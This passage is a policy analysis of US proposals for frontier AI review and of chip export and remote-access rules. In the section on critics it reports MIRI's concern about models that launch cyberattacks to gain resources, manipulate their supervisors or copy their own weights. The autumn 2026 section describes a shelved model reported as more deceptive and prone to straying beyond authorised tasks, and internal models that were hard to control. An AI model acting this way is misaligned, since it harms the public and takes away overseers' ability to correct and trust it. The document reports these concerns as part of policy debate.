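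Under the new policy, a seller's total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to American customers, and the buyer must have rigorous know-your-customer procedures to keep out unauthorized remote users (Federal Register, 2026). PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* explains that the exporter must also give Commerce a list of intended remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. That comes closer to addressing the Megaspeed problem than anything in the senators' bill, because it covers the buyer's own customers.

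In March, Commerce withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to any country, as Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported. In May, it reminded exporters that they need a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips are going to an office elsewhere. That requirement dates from November 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

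These controls still largely didn't cover renting chips. Commerce had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export regulations did not apply to providing computing power through the cloud, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could therefore rent one in another country.

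Under an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100-class chip scores about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so about 750 of them would reach the threshold. Running at 40% of full speed, they would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations.

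The rule addresses two of the weaknesses in the senators' bill. It applies based on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, so customers can't avoid it by using a subsidiary registered elsewhere. It also counts the computing at linked data centres together, which makes splitting it between them less useful. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Commerce is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the details could still change.

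The rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Because it works through export licences, it appears not to cover chips that stay in the United States, which the 2024 cloud rule would have covered. A bipartisan House bill from June 2026, the Cloud Security Act, also addresses rented computing, which its co-sponsor Josh Gottheimer described as China "renting what they can't buy". But the bill is much weaker than the senators' proposal. Cloud providers could choose whether to report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to the news agency IANS in *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

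## From a licence to a power to block release

Under the text of the senators' framework archived by AGORA, a developer would have had to put a covered model through an evaluation and get a licence from the oversight entity before every release. Officials could have considered only whether the model had enough safeguards against the four listed risks.

The licences would have come in tiers. The oversight entity could have allowed open release of low-risk models, letting anyone download the weights, and restricted riskier ones to vetted customers or to "limited public use", a phrase the framework leaves undefined. Tiers make sense because the danger depends a good deal on who can get hold of a model and how. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can watch for suspicious requests and cut off a customer, but it has no such control over downloaded copies. Since users can cheaply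 strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, the open tier would have suited only models that were harmless without them.

The bill has no tiers. The under secretary in charge of the new Commerce office either prohibits a model's release or doesn't. Officials and developers might still have negotiated a compromise, for instance if a developer facing a prohibition offered to keep the weights private.

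The bill also reverses what happens when officials do nothing. A developer that needs a licence has to wait for approval, so delays hold up safe models along with dangerous ones. Under the bill, the developer may release a model unless the under secretary blocks it, which means a dangerous model can be released if officials are slow to act.

### How the review would work

The U.S. Senate bill gives the under secretary a year to design a test that developers would run on their own models. The Office of Senator Maggie Hassan called it a "take-home test". The test would measure whether a model's outputs raise the listed risks above a baseline, which the bill defines as a person's ability to create such a threat without access to a covered model. A model that only repeats what a library book explains equally well would not raise the risk above that baseline.

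A model might help a novice a great deal but a trained virologist hardly at all, so the decision depends largely on which of them the under secretary has in mind. The senators' letter was mostly about non-experts, which suggests the novice is the relevant case.

The baseline also seems to include any model below the 10^26 threshold. Somebody without a covered model could still download Kimi K3, which is very likely below that threshold. As such models improve, the baseline rises, and a new covered model adds less to it. The test could therefore get easier to pass as the world gets more dangerous. But a developer couldn't excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's covered model already gives the same help.

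After running the test, the developer would send the results to the office with written notice that it wanted to release the model. Suppose that the rules were in force by 2026 and that a company had just finished a model called Alder. If everything went badly for the company, the dates might look like this:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 March 2026 | The office accepts the notice and test results |
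| 30 May | Last day to complete a review, if the under secretary chooses to start one |
| 4 June | Last day to announce the result; the under secretary prohibits Alder and explains why |
| 1 July | The company adds safeguards and requests a re-review, which the office must carry out |
| 28 September | Last day to complete the re-review |
| 3 October | Last day to announce the result; the under secretary prohibits Alder again |
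| 5 October | The company appeals to the Secretary of Commerce |
| 3 January 2027 | Last day for the Secretary to confirm or change the decision |

During a review, the office would score the results against a standard rubric and check that the company had followed the rest of the law. It could demand any further material it considered necessary, which might include access to the model. Only a finding that the model posed listed risks to national security that were "insufficiently mitigated" would justify a prohibition. The under secretary could fine a company for ignoring the cybersecurity standards, but couldn't block its model for that reason alone.

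Ten months is close to the worst case. The company could have appealed in June and had an answer by early September. But the first 90 days start only when the office *accepts* the notice, so an office that needed more time could be slow to accept it. The bill doesn't mention court appeals, though the company could probably have sued under general administrative law.

Anyone who knowingly released Alder after the prohibition would face up to ten years in prison. Other breaches carry fines of up to $1 million a day. This leaves a gap, because the under secretary can start a review only after receiving a notice. A company that skipped the test and never filed a notice would risk fines of up to $365 million a year and a court order sought by the Attorney General, but the prison term wouldn't apply because the under secretary would not have prohibited its model.

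### What the text leaves open

The sponsors' announcement says the bill would "ensure a presumption of approval". News coverage such as FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* repeated the promise, but the bill has no such clause. Its procedure somewhat favours developers, because the review is optional and the under secretary must find a risk and give reasons before blocking a release. But the bill doesn't specify whether doubts that arise during a review should be resolved in the developer's favour, so an official who was unsure about a model could conclude that its developer hadn't done enough.

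The bill also does not expressly bar a company from releasing a model during the review. The company must run the test and file its notice, and it may not release a model that the under secretary has prohibited. Read literally, the bill would have let Alder's developer file on 2 March and release on 3 March. The sponsors are very unlikely to have intended this, since the bill calls the procedure a "pre-deployment review". The bill also lets Commerce set timelines by regulation, which may give it enough authority to impose a waiting period.

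The sponsors compared the review to that of CFIUS, the committee on foreign investment, which can force a buyer to give up a company it has already bought. A prohibition issued after release could work similarly for a model on its developer's servers, because the developer could switch it off, but it would not affect weights that people had already downloaded.

A larger gap is that the bill appears to require neither a test nor notice for models used only inside the company, because it defines "deploy" as providing access to a model "outside the custody of the developer". Such a model may not be covered at all, since a covered model must be accessible to users in the United States, and it is unclear whether a company's own employees count as users.

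The word "custody" could also create ambiguity about ordinary releases. A chatbot's weights stay on its developer's servers while the public uses it, so a lawyer might argue that the model never left the developer's custody. The argument would probably fail, because the definition includes anyone who sells or "otherwise provide[s] access" to a model, but clearer drafting would have ruled it out.

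### Supporters and critics

The day after the sponsors introduced the bill, the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) argued that it would add a great deal of security "at little or no cost to innovation". The group, which lobbied for AI safety laws, liked the combination of a short deadline for officials and severe penalties for companies. Its case is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can take back a mistaken release. Three months of checking is a modest burden for avoiding one, and it would fall only on companies that work with the largest models.

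Still, "little or no cost" understates the effect of a delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described even a six-week delay as "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The full review could take twice as long. A delay that applied to every American developer would change their relative positions less, but it would give foreign developers time to catch up.

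Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, supported the bill as a bipartisan starting point for the next Congress. Its president, Brad Carson, said that Congress couldn't leave AI risk until the last minute, as it does with government funding. MacKenzie's announcement for the group, *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, describes the bill as a safeguard against both misuse and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The bill deals with misalignment only where it leads to one of the listed risks.

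MIRI objected mainly to that limit when it commented on the framework in May 2024. It called the proposal an excellent first step but wanted officials to evaluate "model autonomy" as well, meaning whether a model might, for example, launch a cyberattack to get more resources, manipulate the people supervising it, or copy its own weights to a less secure place. A user with good intentions could set off such behaviour, so keeping terrorists away from the model wouldn't prevent it. For this reason, MIRI called for tests during development and for security measures against the model as well as against thieves.

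MIRI admitted that these evaluations would be hard to design. In a misuse test, experts pick the most dangerous tasks and see whether a person with the model can do them. An autonomy test has to establish everything the model can do, and researchers don't know how to tell whether they have drawn out its full abilities. The outside audits that MIRI wanted didn't depend on solving this problem, though a senator could reasonably have objected to officials blocking a model with a test nobody trusts. The bill left the testing to developers, and officials could choose whether to review the results.

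Critics of premarket licensing object to the whole approach. Thierer (2024) made the case against it on behalf of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, in *R Street Submits Regulatory Comments*, a month before the framework appeared. He was writing about open models and licensing in general. He quoted an open-source developer who warned that people working from "dorm rooms and dining tables" couldn't comply with premarket licensing, and a researcher who feared that a few companies would control the frontier. He also pointed out that books and websites have long described how to build weapons, and that open models let many people find and fix flaws.

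The objection about dorm rooms mostly doesn't apply to the senators' framework, because nobody trains a model with 10^26 operations at home. It is stronger against the bill, which would require even a small firm that had only fine-tuned a covered model to test its version before releasing it. The bill partly addresses the point about weapons instructions, since the baseline allows for what people can find elsewhere.

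Thierer's argument about foreign competition has held up better. He wrote that American rules don't limit what developers elsewhere can do. In 2023, Meta had the largest open model for less than two months before a laboratory in Abu Dhabi released one two and a half times as large. Kimi K3 is a more recent example, from China. The senators' bill could have kept a foreign company from offering a covered model in the United States, but not from publishing the model's weights abroad.

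Thierer would have the law deal with harmful uses and the people responsible for them. That works for fraud, which police can investigate afterwards, but it is much less reassuring for a biological weapon. He also acknowledged that controlling how people use an open model after its release is a significant challenge.

### Who could stop a release under later proposals

Lawmakers, the White House and the companies have since proposed some form of review, and they disagree most about who should have the power to stop a release.

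| Proposal | Who could stop a release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | The Energy Department, if the developer doesn't take part in testing | Not passed |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | No one; reviews are voluntary | In force |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Only the developer | Company proposal |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | Not passed |
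| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | The government, after mandatory testing | Outline for legislation |

According to Biometric Update, Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would allow a developer to release a model only if it complied with the Energy Department's testing programme. The bill does not seem to require that the model pass the tests. Coyle (2025), who writes a blog on chemical plant security, argued that the bill gives the department no regulatory power over models as such, but that compulsory disclosure backed by penalties is still a form of regulation. The fines start at $1 million a day, which was the maximum under the bill from Romney and his fellow senators. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill had not advanced since it was referred to committee in September 2025.

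Trump's June 2026 order took the opposite approach. It expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency had 60 days to design a voluntary scheme and set a threshold for the models it would cover. The threshold is based on a model's hacking ability, measured by a classified benchmark, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Measuring ability avoids some of the problems with counting operations. But even the 30-day review window is voluntary, and Trump had rejected a stronger draft hours before he was due to sign it, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

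OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would make evaluation by CAISI compulsory for the most capable models once the centre had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response, but the developer would still decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

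Khan's (2026) critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, which shares the blueprint's title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, described this as a government red team with a disclosure requirement. Khan pointed out that it would constrain companies least when CAISI was busiest, and suggested giving the centre a limited extension when it ran late. Her criticism also applies to the senators' bill, which does give the under secretary the power to block a release, but an overworked office might never use it.

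The FRONTIER Act divides oversight between private auditors and the government. Very large developers would have to hire an independent auditor, licensed by Commerce, with access to their unredacted records at any time. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only on a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day.

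A developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. This process is closer to a presumption of approval than anything in the senators' text. The U.S. House of Representatives bill also sets a high bar for intervention, defining a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Officials wouldn't routinely examine a model before release, so they would depend on the auditor or the developer to notice the danger.

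In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) goes further than the senators did. He opposes a general pause but wants government agencies or licensed outsiders to test every frontier model, including for loss of control. The government could then block a release, or even training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that Amodei also wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The senators' bill included some elements of such a process, namely deadlines, written reasons and an appeal. Anthropic can afford this testing more easily than a newcomer could, which is a reason to examine the details closely once there is a bill.

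In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a House committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add language on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). By the end of November, federal legislation had largely stalled. Both bills will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first. Democrats will then control both houses and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton he expects Trump to veto whatever they pass.

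### Two cases from autumn 2026

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). It was reportedly more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. Earlier that month, Lehane (2026) had written in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI would slow or stop systems it couldn't sufficiently safeguard. The company did this without a legal requirement, which is a fair point in favour of voluntary measures.

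The senators' bill might well have allowed the same model to be released. Deception isn't one of the listed risks, so to block it the under secretary would have needed evidence that the model made, say, a cyberattack more likely. Two years earlier, MIRI had asked for tests of this kind of behaviour. A company with lower standards than OpenAI's could also have released a similar model, which is why Amodei, who warns that "all it takes is the defection of one company", thinks voluntary restraint isn't enough.

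In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to control in internal tests. Some employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Models kept internal would never come up for review under the senators' bill. A law that applies only to release could make the problem worse, since a company that expected to be barred from releasing a model could use it internally instead. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

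Under the framework, officials would at least have known that a company was about to train such a model, but its licence, too, applied only to release. Under OpenAI's blueprint, outside assessors would report on powerful internal models. Only the FRONTIER Act and Amodei's plan would let the government stop a company from using such a model internally. For now, the companies set their own limits. OpenAI requires an alignment evaluation before wider internal use of Astra, and Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones.
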